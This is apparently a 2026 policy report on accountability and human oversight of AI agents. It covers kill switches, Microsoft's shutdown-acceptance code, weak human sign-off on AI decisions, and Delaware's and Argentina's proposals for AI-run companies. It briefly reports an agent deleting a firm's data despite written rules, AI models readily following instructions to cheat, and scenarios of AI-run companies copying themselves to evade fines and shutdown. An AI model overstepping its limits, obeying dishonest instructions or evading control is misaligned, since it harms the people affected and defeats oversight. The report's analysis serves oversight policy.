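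A central system called Control Room can also stop the output of any model in OpenAI's research infrastructure within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system keeps working when other systems fail, and models stop producing output if Control Room itself breaks down. Singapore's advice that an agent should not act when it can't reach a reviewer follows the same principle.

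The 35 seconds begin when somebody decides to intervene. Control Room would have saved the staff in September more than two hours if they had wanted to stop the run at once and lacked a quick way to do it, but very little time if they spent those hours working out whether the alert was serious. Stopping a model sooner also can't undo what it has already done, and Control Room covers research, not the agents that OpenAI's customers run in their own businesses.

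OpenAI has also proposed requiring developers to document their safety measures before continuing any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Ideally the document would be a "safety case", a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, as in aviation. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes this as a goal OpenAI is still working towards. A safety case would make accountability easier because the people who approved a run could not later be vague about what they had believed. This would work only if someone independent read the safety case and could refuse permission.

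### Microsoft's draft code

Control Room stops a model by cutting off its output. Microsoft wants models that also accept being stopped. Its draft code of conduct for its own models, published in September 2026, ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026). Under the draft, a model must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task if it could succeed only by working around the rules.

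If the agent that deleted PocketOS's data had followed a rule like Microsoft's, it would have reported its credential problem, and a person could have fixed it. But the agent already had written rules against what it did, so a code helps only if training makes models follow it reliably. Microsoft had not yet used its draft in training, and it plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

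Even a perfectly obedient model would solve only part of the problem. In the production web, the main obstacle to shutdown is that no company wants to order it. The credit director whose bank has no loan officers has the same difficulty, even with an agent that would switch off immediately.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments on AI safety. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

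The Accord set no dates, but the companies agreed to some in December. By 31 December 2026 each must form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each must have minimum internal standards for those controls, and should aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the pledges are still voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

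The internal teams would give each company people whose job is to notice harmful behaviour. Their role resembles that of the safety lead in the experiment by Srinivasan and colleagues, but that lead also had the authority to change any file. A team that could only write reports would have less effect. The auditors would be outside the company's chain of command and could question its staff. However, each company hires its own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason not to upset the client.

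The Accord is weakest on consequences. A company that missed a deadline would get bad publicity, but it wouldn't owe a fine under the Accord. The FTC might still try to enforce some of these voluntary commitments, because it has often treated a broken public promise to consumers as deception. Its chairman, Ferguson, is also a vice chair of the government task force that agreed on the dates.

The Accord's published deadlines also don't give the government a way to stop a model. Two members of Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, responded to the July breach with a bill that would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous system. A rival bill from Senator John Kennedy would leave the power to shut down a system with the companies, but Senator Rand Paul blocked it in September. The difference matters most when a company doesn't want to stop, because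 only the first bill would let someone outside the company make that decision.

Some experts doubt that either kind of switch would be enough. Stan reports that large models run in data centres around the world, that engineers design these centres to keep working when one part fails, and that a company may not control all of them. An AI-run company that could copy itself would be even harder to shut down. The automatic stop at OpenAI failed on 20 September, two days after California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an order telling state officials to advance a kill switch for the most powerful models and to check regularly that it works.

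## Whether people who sign off on AI decisions judge them

A kill switch works only if someone who is watching decides to use it. The tests of a named person and of real power similarly depend on the people who must answer for an AI system's decisions looking at them and stopping the bad ones. In its remark about the "mirage" of human approval, Andon Labs assumes that they won't. Researchers have studied this by interviewing people who do this work and by planting errors for reviewers to find. Most results suggest that sign-off as companies usually practise it works poorly, but reviewers do much better under some conditions.

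### Three Mile Island and the moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and draws attention away from the people who designed and managed it.

One of Elish's examples is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Early on 28 March 1979, two workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off water that carried heat away from the reactor. The reactor shut itself down as planned, but a relief valve jammed open and cooling water began draining out. The control room had no direct gauge for the reactor's water level, so the operators judged it by the level in another tank, which stayed full. They concluded the system had too much water and switched off the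 backup pumps, and over a third of the reactor's core melted.

Two weeks later the *Los Angeles Times* blamed "human error" in a front-page headline. A presidential commission wrote that without human failures the accident would have been a minor incident, though it also criticised how people ran the plant more generally. The operators did make mistakes, but Elish points out that managers had known about the clogging for weeks and kept the reactor running, and that the control room gave the operators the wrong information.

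One accident can't show how often this happens, and these operators were running a plant, not approving a computer's decisions. A bank employee who must tell a customer that the software has refused her loan is closer to what worries critics of sign-off.

### Workers who explain decisions they did not make

In *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers who regularly used decision-making software, and found that it played three roles. It was an "assistant" to the six doctors, because they could ignore its suggestions and made the final decision. It was an "arbiter" for the five bankers and loan officers, who had to tell customers whether it had approved or refused their loans. It was a "manager" for the other five, who included two crew members at a chain and a recruiting director, because people normally had to follow its assignments or recommendations.

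The bankers came closest to being moral crumple zones. "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me," one said. A loan officer had seen two customers in very similar situations get opposite answers, and could only apologise. Two branch managers described customers whose bankruptcies had followed natural disasters or problems with medical insurance. The managers thought the system had missed these circumstances, but they had few ways to add context or change the result. Lee and colleagues call this an "accountability-authority asymmetry", in which workers still answer for outcomes after the authority to decide has moved to the software.

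The recruiting director's team could overrule the software, but only those who disagreed with it had to explain why. That gives a reviewer a reason to agree even when she has doubts. Singapore's advice to get written reasons before an approval as well as before a rejection would help here.

Sixteen interviews can't show how common each role is. All the assistants were in healthcare and all the arbiters were in finance, so the study also can't separate the effect of the role from the effect of the industry.

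Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić (2025), in *‘Let Me Explain’*, studied the same problem in a German bank, a plant-breeding company and the recruitment department of a consumer goods firm. Between 2018 and 2025 they watched people at work and held 139 interviews and informal conversations. In each company, senior managers had introduced an AI tool to make decisions that experts used to make. The experts couldn't easily overrule the tool but still had to present its decisions. The bank's loan consultants, for example, had a one-page list of rules that approximated why the AI had refused a loan.

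*When Employees Are Held Accountable for AI-Generated Decisions* (Harvard Business Review, 2026), a summary by the researchers, reports that the employees rarely passed on the AI's output unchanged. When they could learn what their clients needed, they adapted their explanations, and the clients were more willing to accept the decisions. Experts who didn't adapt their explanations left clients with decisions they couldn't understand, and lost authority as a result.

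Customers may well be better off with a good explanation, but their acceptance doesn't show that the AI was right. A loan consultant who persuasively explains a mistaken refusal may discourage the customer from appealing. The consultant also has only an approximation of the AI's reasons, so they can't tell whether their explanation is true.

### The Cigna claim reviews

Doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had the formal authority that the loan consultants lacked. Cigna's software, PxDx, flagged claims where the procedure didn't match the patient's diagnosis, and a company doctor then signed the denials. In March 2023 ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Cigna replied that the press had mischaracterised PxDx, which it called a simple tool for speeding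 up payments to doctors.

Every denial had a doctor's name on it, so a register of owners would have shown nothing wrong. A defender of the process could argue that spotting a mismatch between two codes needs no medical judgement. If so, the software was making the decisions, and the signatures only made it look as if a doctor had considered the patient.

Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023 (*Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*). In a joint scheduling report of May 2025, they accused the company of using PxDx to deny thousands of claims "en masse without meaningful medical review". Hilton, in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, reports that Judge Dale Drozd rejected some of their legal claims but gave them a chance to amend the complaint. The insurance broker NFP notes that the court let the suit proceed.

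By August 2026 the two sides were still exchanging evidence. According to their joint stipulation that month, Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and its witnesses would give a single set of depositions for this case and a second class action in Connecticut. So three years after the suit began, the court had not decided whether the doctors' sign-offs counted as medical reviews. This delay is a weakness of relying on lawsuits to police sign-off, because a company can save money with quick reviews for years before a court examines what its reviewers did.

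### How many planted errors reviewers find

Cigna's doctors had almost no time to review decisions, so their case is weak evidence about reviewers who do examine them. Experiments with planted errors are more informative because the researchers know which errors a careful reviewer should have found.

Anthropic ran a large experiment of this kind with its programming agent, Claude Code, which can ask its user for permission before it acts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. As with the reviewers in Singapore's audits, a high approval rate could mean that most requests were safe. Anthropic therefore paid 1,053 professional testers, through a research vendor, to work with the agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one of the ordinary requests. Of the testers,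 143 (13.6%) refused it. They refused about 17% of such commands early in a session but about 5% after they had answered 50 or more requests.

An automatic check blocked 89.0% of the same commands. The testers stopped only six commands that the check would have allowed, so using both would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%. This strongly supports Andon Labs' view of routine approvals.

Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing the approvals with its automatic check, so it had an interest in the result. The testers were not working on their own projects, and an engineer whose own database was at risk might read more carefully. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the check blocked in the experiment, and a check that blocked every command would have caught every dangerous one. The objection about the testers applies less to Anthropic's data from real use.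 Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. But users chose which mode to work in, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

Approving single commands is also the least demanding kind of review. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied a kind closer to what the test of real power requires. They gave 36 people who could program in Python a set of requirements and an AI agent that wrote the code. The participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, question the agent, and decide when the work was good enough. They had information, authority and at least basic competence, and the researchers had told them that the built-in checks covered only basic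 functions.

Each participant did six tasks in two rounds. In each round the agent wrote one correct program, one with an error that made the checks fail, and one with a "silent" error that the checks missed. Participants found and fixed 28% of the silent errors in the first round. They then saw how their first three programs had really performed, and in the second round they fixed 51%.

In 79% of the cases where people missed a silent error, they rated their confidence that the program met every requirement at four or five out of five. A bank would therefore learn very little by asking its reviewers how sure they were. Python beginners fixed 17% of the silent errors and advanced programmers fixed 57%, but experience with AI agents made no difference.

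Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent error and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, so the figures don't prove that longer reviews would catch more errors. The study was also small, and the share of errors fixed ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest. Even so, the study shows that people can have real power over a piece of work and still approve it with a serious fault.

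### Calling the agent an employee

How a company describes its agents may affect how well people check their work. Kropp and colleagues reported that managers found 18% fewer errors when they believed an AI employee had done the work. *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), the working paper behind their article, reports a more limited result.

The researchers surveyed 1,261 managers in finance and human resources, and 813 of them completed the experiment properly. Each had 20 minutes to find errors in up to five budgets or job descriptions. The documents were the same for everyone, but some managers read that they had drafted them with an AI tool, some that an AI employee called ALEX-3 had written them, and some that a human employee called Alex had. Across all the managers, the label made no detectable difference to how well they reviewed the documents.

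The AI employee label made a difference only for managers whose companies already listed AI agents on their organisation charts. Of those surveyed, 23% said their companies did. In this group, the label lowered a combined score for finding real errors and avoiding false alarms by about 16%, compared with the tool label. It also raised the share who asked for another review by 22 percentage points, even though an unnecessary request cost them money. When these managers divided responsibility for the documents, they gave themselves 9 points less and the AI system 8 points more. The human employee label did not have these effects.

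The group was small. If 23% of the 813 managers belonged to it, only about 60 of them read each label. The researchers also didn't choose which companies put agents on their charts, so something else about those companies might explain the result, although company size, industry and managers' own use of AI did not.

The result is plausible because these managers had seen their companies treat agents as staff, while the others may have taken ALEX-3 as a figure of speech. In *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, Krass describes a company with an agent named Kevin, where people responded to errors by asking "Why did Kevin make a mistake?" In HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Wiles recommends that every agent have a human owner who is responsible if it does something wrong. The experiment gives a reason for this advice but didn't test it, because none of the three groups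 had a separately named owner.

### Delegation and honesty

A manager can also avoid judging a decision by giving an instruction vague enough that the AI system has to choose the method. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, using a game in which people rolled a die in private and earned more for reporting higher numbers. In the first experiment, 597 people either reported ten rolls themselves or had a machine do it.

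| How people reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| They reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| They told the machine what to report for each roll | about 75% |
| They chose example data to train the machine | about 50% |
| They set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by the moral discomfort of cheating. Someone who writes a rule that turns a two into a six has to admit that she is cheating, but someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the method to the machine. The 15% figure somewhat exaggerates the contrast. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so a person who wanted a little more profit without thinking about how the machine would get it counted as a partial cheat. But the main findings held when the researchers compared the reported numbers instead.

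Companies often instruct agents the way the dial did. People Managing People's *Who Gets to Disagree With the Model?* (2026) gives the example of a manager who tells an agent to fill vacancies faster, which specifies an outcome but leaves every judgement about the method to the system. Under the named-person test, that manager should have to answer for the method too. If she knows this in advance, she has a reason to ask how the agent will do it.

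A later experiment gives some of the best evidence for keeping people in the chain. Köbis and colleagues had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language for both a human and an AI agent. They found no clear evidence that people asked the AI to cheat more than they asked the human. But when 975 other people received the instructions, about half refused when told to cheat fully, even though complying would have earned them money. The AI models overwhelmingly obeyed. Explicit prohibitions reduced their cheating but usually didn't end it.

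The models included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old, so current systems may not obey at the same rate. The human result should last longer, though only a few cents were at stake, and an employee who could lose her job might refuse less often. The result suggests that people are better at some kinds of judgement than others. The participants who refused didn't need technical skill or a long file to see that an instruction was dishonest, whereas the programmers had to search for an error without any clues.

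### When review works

People check AI more carefully when they are held accountable. RAND's *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025) reports that automation bias fell when researchers made participants accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Knowing more about AI was a less reliable remedy. In a study of software that advises doctors, people with moderate knowledge of AI relied on it too much, more than novices or experts did. In six experiments with 1,370 participants, Le and Kunz studied "AI complacency", where employees deliberately don't check AI output even when it contains systematic errors. They attributed it to a lack of accountability for monitoring.

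These findings support the test of a named person, but how strongly depends on what the person answers for. A reviewer can control how carefully she checks, but often can't control whether the AI system fails. The operators at Three Mile Island would have been blamed for a meltdown under any arrangement, but they still lacked a working gauge. General scrutiny may not be enough either. Anthropic's testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the evaluation concerned dangerous commands, and most approved one. Similarly, in the teams of AI agents that Srinivasan and colleagues studied, a specific job with the authority to do it worked better than a general reminder of responsibility.

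Feedback probably helps as well. The programmers in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues nearly doubled their success after seeing their results, although some of the gain may have come from practice, because no group did both rounds without feedback. A reminder that the agent can fail seems to lose its effect quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent errors that came directly after a task in which the checks had visibly failed, but only one of 11 when a correct program came in between. These numbers are small, but they suggest that a bank should tell its reviewers about their mistakes more often than once a year.

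Companies can also choose what they ask people to review. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's users rejected only 3% of requests to run a command, but 39% of the plances the agent proposed before starting work. A user may reject a plan because she has changed her mind, so not all of the rejected plans were mistaken. But she is at least reading the plan, which contains the choices on which her opinion matters most. Experienced users seem to move towards this kind of supervision by themselves. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that this share rises with experience. Yet experienced users interrupt the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, according to the Anthropic data in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI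 agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

Reviewers who don't check may be acting rationally in their own interest. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a rational worker who decides how much to delegate to AI and how much effort to put into checking its work. In the model, very small differences in workers' ability to verify can lead them to behave very differently. AI makes reliable verifiers more valuable to their employer, while other workers delegate too much and check too little, even without any psychological bias. A company that gives everyone the same agent could therefore get good oversight from some staff and almost none from others.

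Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that motivating people to check an AI's decisions becomes harder and more expensive as its failures become rarer. Suppose a careful check takes effort that a reviewer values at £1, and the bank pays a bonus for each error found. A £100 bonus makes checking worthwhile if one decision in 100 is wrong, but the bonus has to be £10,000 if the agent improves until only one in 10,000 is wrong.

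Planted errors would let the bank pay smaller bonuses more often. If it put one false file in every 100 and paid the bonus for catching those too, a £100 bonus would again be enough. The total cost would stay about the same, at roughly £1 per file. The planted errors would have to resemble the agent's real ones, or reviewers could learn to recognise them, collect the bonus and approve everything else.

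## Whether the law should allow a company with no human in charge

Company law seldom requires a bank to have people check its AI agent's decisions. It more often requires a human director. More than two-thirds of Fortune 500 companies have their legal home in Delaware (Quinn, 2026, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*), and every director of a Delaware corporation must be a natural person, meaning a human being. A British company can have other companies as directors, but at least one director must be a natural person.

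Both rules guarantee that a person is named, but not that the person has real power. A director who approves whatever the software recommends still counts as a director. She risks breaching her duty of care, but perhaps nobody will want to sue her if the company has a single, satisfied owner. The rules do give a court, a liquidator or a prosecutor at least one person to question.

### Companies without members

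An American limited liability company (LLC) can avoid even this requirement. Its owners, called members, don't need a board of directors. They can appoint another company as manager, and they set most of the LLC's rules in an operating agreement.

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued in 2014 that these freedoms allow a company with no people in it. A founder sets up an LLC with herself as the only member. She adopts an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a certain piece of software decides, transfers property to the company, and resigns. If the company survives her departure, it can own the property, sign contracts and sue, and the software controls it without being a legal person itself.

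Under a model law that several states have adopted, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern argued that the founder can override this default rule in the operating agreement. Where she can't, he suggested setting up two LLCs that own each other, so that each has a member.

Critics, among them the lawyer Matthew Scherer, think this misreads the statutes. They read the 90 days as time for a dead member's heirs to find a successor, and they doubt that legislators created ownerless companies by failing to forbid them. An operating agreement also binds a company to its members, so it is unclear who could enforce or amend it once there are none. Delaware's LLC law dissolves a company without members unless somebody joins within a set period. A judge could treat two companies that own each other as an evasion of the same rule.

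Other scholars accept Bayern's conclusion. Vanderbilt Law School, describing an article by Daniel Gervais and John Nay, says that the legal framework for "zero-member LLCs" already exists. Lynn LoPucki, an American law professor, also found that several jurisdictions already had suitable legal structures, according to *Development of management systems using artificial intelligence systems and machine learning methods* (2025).

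In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), LoPucki argued that it is dangerous to allow companies controlled only by software, because they would do best in crime, where having nobody to imprison is a competitive advantage. They could also move to whichever country had the weakest rules. Governments often don't know who controls the companies they register, and they compete for registration fees, so LoPucki doubted that any would adopt effective restrictions.

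### Who could form Delaware's new company

Delaware now proposes to openly create the kind of company that Bayern thought a founder could improvise. In July 2026 its secretary of state, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, and Nay announced the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC). By then Nay had founded Norm Ai, a firm that encodes law into AI systems. An AI agent would be the company's legal manager. Companies would first test the form in a regulatory sandbox, a temporary programme in which the state can relax some rules while it supervises the results.

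The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft dated 2 June, would open the sandbox only to organisations formed under Delaware law. An individual could not apply directly, but could easily form an ordinary LLC and apply through that. The applicant would have to describe the risks to the public, explain how it would wind down the test, and swear that it could switch off the agent. The applicant could also ask for exemptions from particular state rules, but the agency in charge of each rule could refuse. No exemption could cover criminal or consumer protection law.

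A committee with ten voting members, including the attorney general and the chief justice, would decide on each application. A successful applicant would form an AIC and become its only member. An AIC could not be a member of another AIC. It could pursue any lawful purpose except banking, and would have 24 months to complete its test.

During the test, an AIC could deal only with "counterparties", which the draft defines as organisations, not individuals. A business like Andon Market therefore could not sell mugs to passers-by. This rule would protect consumers from bad bargains with an experimental company, but it would not protect people from accidents. For example, a courier could still fall on unlit steps outside a warehouse that an AIC ran for another firm.

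### What the human could do

The draft requires the member to designate a human "member representative" to act on its behalf. The representative receives legal papers and can be brought into Delaware's courts, but doesn't need expertise in AI or any particular rank. A parent company could appoint a junior employee who had to ask permission before doing anything to the agent.

The member has much more power. It can retrain or replace the agent, read all of the AIC's records and close the company at any time. If the AIC loses its agent, the member must designate a new one within 30 days and run the business until then. However, the member can itself be a company, and nothing in the draft stops that company from letting another AI agent make its decisions, as long as the company is not an AIC.

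The member also owes the AIC duties of loyalty and care, which resemble those of a director. But only the member may sue in the AIC's name, so it would have to sue itself for its own carelessness, at least until a court appointed someone else to wind up the company.

The state's secretary of state could suspend a test at once and order the AIC to dissolve if she had reasonable grounds to think it was breaking the law or harming residents. Creditors and the attorney general could also ask a court to dissolve an AIC that was short of capital or acting outside its stated purpose. Under the test of correction, the AIC is much better than Bayern's memberless LLC, which might have nobody with the power or a reason to close it.

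### Who would pay

An AIC would owe its own debts and could be sued in its own name. Because software can't legally know or intend anything, the draft would have courts presume that the AIC knew whatever its agent knew or could work out, and that the agent intended the consequences an ordinarily prudent person would have foreseen. A supplier who believed an AIC had deceived it would no longer need to find a dishonest employee. The agent would also have to keep a signed record of each of its actions.

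The AIC would also have to be "adequately capitalized". It would have to be able to pay its debts when they fall due, and its assets would have to exceed its liabilities by more than a minimum that the secretary of state sets. It would have to hold at least that minimum in cash or safe short-term investments. The draft gives no figure for the minimum, and it makes insurance optional.

If the minimum were $100,000, an AIC with $400,000 in assets, including $100,000 in cash, and $250,000 in debts would qualify. If its agent then destroyed a customer's data and caused a $5 million loss, the company would owe $5.25 million and could pay less than eight cents of every dollar.

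It is unclear whether the customer could collect the rest from the member. A member is not liable merely because the AIC acted as its agent or instrument, provided the AIC had adequate capital at the time. But the member must also add money "as necessary to keep the AIC adequately capitalized", and creditors can enforce that duty. Read literally, the duty would require the member in this example to contribute more than $4.95 million, and limited liability would protect the member very little. Another clause, however, protects members from liability "by way of contribution or otherwise". The drafters presumably did not mean to cancel that protection, so a court might well limit the duty to ordinary business losses, though the legislature could settle the question by adding a sentence to the law.

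The protection has exceptions. A member is liable if it used the AIC for fraud or a "willful" violation of law, which the draft defines to include violations the member should have known about. It is also liable if it allowed business that it knew, or should have known, was outside the AIC's stated purpose. A victim can still sue the member for its own conduct, such as giving an untested agent control of a building's safety lighting.

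Even so, the draft protects members more than ordinary LLC law does in one respect. Courts sometimes hold an owner liable because a company was merely the owner's instrument. Under the draft, they could not hold a member liable on that ground if the AIC had adequate capital. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the principal drafter, told Spotlight Delaware that the incentive to take part was the chance to test an autonomous company behind a liability shield.

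### Delaware's case and Comer's objections

Patibanda-Sanchez and Nay argued in Fortune (2026) that banning autonomous businesses would fail and that the better answer "is to wrap AI in legal form". A registered company gives victims a definite party to sue and makes the agent's conduct traceable. Patrick Callahan, who chaired the committee that developed the proposal, said agents were already making transactions and no party was clearly accountable when things went wrong. Delaware could learn from a small supervised test before writing permanent rules. Lawrence Cunningham, who directs a centre for corporate governance at the University of Delaware, told WHYY that the state would be "irresponsible to ignore this" (*Legal experts question who’s liable as Delaware pursues AI-run companies idea*).

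Callahan's claim is truer of anonymous agents than of businesses. When an airline's chatbot misled a customer, the tribunal readily held the airline responsible. If a Delaware firm uses an agent, its counterparties can already sue the firm. An AIC would give them a new defendant and might make it harder to hold the firm liable. Patibanda-Sanchez disagrees. "We're not trying to shield liability," she said, explaining that the state wanted to define where liability falls.

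The state also has a financial interest. Taxes and fees on companies already bring Delaware more than $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue, and each AIC would pay $1,000 a year. Patibanda-Sanchez told the committee that a new kind of company would be "a huge benefit". LoPucki was worried about this competition for fees.

On 26 October 2026 James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, warning that the state's plan could help owners escape liability for reckless or harmful acts by their AI systems. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that he asked for documents on safety assessments and the industry's involvement, and said the investigation could lead to federal limits on state AI initiatives. A machine-written summary, Le Fil IA's *Pas d'humain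 aux commandes* (2026), adds that he feared opaque interests were using state AI initiatives to capture regulation and reduce competition.

Comer's objection about liability is partly right. The exceptions apply to a member who used the AIC to break the law, but they probably do not apply to one who set up a lawful business and then gave it little attention while the agent broke the law on its own. Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, also thought the liability shield was too generous and its justification underdeveloped.

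Some evidence supports his concern about capture, but it does not prove wrongdoing. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* points out that the official who would run the programme wrote the proposal with the founder of the firm building it. Delaware's Department of State declined to tell WHYY whether it was paying Norm Ai. Under the draft, the secretary of state would chair the committee, appoint two of its voting members, administer the sandbox and set the minimum capital. Applicants could not appeal the committee's decisions. The committee would have to publish a final report, but the records companies submitted would be exempt from the state's freedom of information law, so journalists and competitors could not check the report against them.

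Another critic, David Hoffman of the University of Pennsylvania, called this form of company "a solution in search of a problem". Christopher Bruner of the University of Georgia saw no overall plan for dealing with the harm such companies might cause.

As of 19 November 2026, nobody had introduced the bill in Delaware's General Assembly, according to Quinn. Legislators could take it up when they return in January 2027. Because it imposes a tax, it would need the votes of three-fifths of the members of each house. The law would expire 36 months after enactment unless legislators extended it, but Patibanda-Sanchez has said she wants to make the AIC permanent if the test goes well.

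### Argentina's non-human corporation

Javier Milei, Argentina's president, proposed a more radical form of company in June 2026. AI agents or robots would run this "non-human corporation", which could sign contracts and hold assets (Stanciuc, 2026, *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans*). It could have human shareholders but wouldn't need any. The government had sent the bill to Congress by early July, and press reports in December still described the new form as a proposal.

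The most autonomous version would be modelled on a decentralised autonomous organisation, a group run by software rules on a blockchain (a shared digital ledger). Even this version needs two human roles. A legal representative would act for the company whenever the law requires a person's signature. A promoter, the person who sets up the company, would have unlimited liability for its obligations at formation.

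If "at formation" covers only what the company owes when it starts, such as registration costs and its first contracts, the promoter's unlimited liability would be of little help to someone the company injured three years later. A company without shareholders also has no owners who could replace its agent or shut it down for losing their money. Courts and regulators would have to do this instead, and they usually learn about problems later than an owner would.

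### Power and exposure to loss

Requiring a human is most useful when that person can stop the company and will lose something if they don't. Delaware's draft doesn't guarantee either. An individual member has extensive power and stands to lose her investment, and perhaps more. But if the member is a company, the only human the draft requires is the representative, who has whatever power the member delegates and doesn't become liable for the AIC's debts by taking the job.

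Argentina's bill assigns power and financial risk to different roles. The representative can refuse to sign some documents, but this power is limited because an agent would make most of its contracts without a signature. The promoter is exposed to loss but, as promoter, has no continuing control over the agent. If a company's first contracts went badly because of something the agent did on its own, the promoter could become a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a system they had little control over, with unlimited liability.

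Each proposal would be fairly easy to fix. Delaware could require the representative to have authority to stop the agent, and make that person answerable for failing to take reasonable steps, as Britain does with senior bankers. Argentina could give the promoter the power to suspend the company at any time while the promoter remains liable. Either change would make the job less attractive, so companies would have to pay more to fill it or give the person better information.

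### Companies that copy themselves

Erik Hoel of Bicameral Labs and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, think a company with no human in charge is dangerous because software can copy itself. Markovic (2026) describes their paper on what they call machine corporations, or M-corps, in *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*.

Their argument starts with punishment. Suppose an illegal scheme would earn a company $10 million, and there is a 25% chance that a regulator will catch it and impose a $20 million fine. The expected fine is $5 million, so a company that cared only about money would go ahead. A human executive would also face a 25% chance of prosecution and perhaps prison, which might stop her. An M-corp has nobody to imprison, so it risks only a fine or dissolution.

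Copying then weakens the fine. If the M-corp moves its money to sister companies and keeps only $100,000, the regulator can collect at most that amount from it, so the expected loss falls from $5 million to $25,000. Dissolution also stops being an effective penalty, because the same software continues in another company with the same contacts and plans, whereas the staff of a human-run firm that closes scatter and have to explain themselves to new employers.

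Hoel and Aguirre imagine thousands of M-corps registered in the Marshall Islands, which already recognises decentralised autonomous organisations, and trading in America or Europe. When regulators pursue one, the group files legal challenges, moves whatever assets it can and creates new companies to hold them. LoPucki described much of this earlier. According to a passage quoted in *Human Indignity* (2018), founders could form a company in some places within an hour for $70, so a thousand companies would cost $70,000. If copies existed in three jurisdictions, an order against one and a seizure from another would not affect the third.

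Human criminals already hide behind chains of shell companies. Courts can reverse transfers made to cheat creditors and sometimes treat a group of companies as one. Each order takes months, but people can manage only so many shell companies before they make mistakes or fall out with one another. Copies of an AI agent could manage thousands and move the money again before a court had ruled on the first transfer.

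The argument is weaker where a human owner takes the profits. Prosecutors can charge an owner who directed a crime, and can follow payments to her even if the companies keep changing. The argument is strongest for a company with no owner or a well-hidden one. Bayern described such a company, and Argentina's bill would permit it. Delaware's sandbox would prevent most of the scenario, because a committee must approve every AIC and no AIC can own another. An AIC might still be able to set up ordinary LLCs, which the draft does not forbid, and a permanent law might drop the committee.

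AI agents can also create other agents inside one company, and *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that they can now do so without registering the new agents or recording the legal authority under which each one acts. An investigator could then learn from the company's registration whom to sue, but not which of its agents caused the harm or whether the rest were still running.

Hoel and Aguirre would bar a company from operating in a country unless the authorities can identify a person who really controls it and is responsible for its conduct. They would create a national register in which each agent has an identifier, like a number plate, linked to a human supervisor. They would also ban AI reasoning that people can't read, because prosecutors need evidence of intent and may have to search millions of documents for it. Developers of opaque agents would bear more of the liability for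 harm. International rules against money laundering could require banks to refuse M-corps as customers.

The banking rule may be the most practical, because it doesn't depend on the cooperation of the country where an M-corp registers. A company registered in the Marshall Islands that wants to pay suppliers in Ohio will usually need a bank that must obey American law. It could pay in cryptocurrency instead, but many suppliers would refuse.

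The requirement for a human in control is harder to enforce. Hoel and Aguirre admit they have not worked out how to stop people from accepting money to pose as the responsible human, or how far one country can restrict companies formed in another. Someone paid to pose this way would satisfy a registrar and might go to prison, but would not make the company behave better. A regulator would have to check whether the person could really stop the agent, perhaps by asking them, without warning, to demonstrate it.

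Existing law covers part of the problem. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm by itself. This helps a victim who has found a defendant. At least four American states also prohibit legal personhood for AI, but Hoel and Aguirre point out that these bans don't cover M-corps, because they are ordinary companies run by software.

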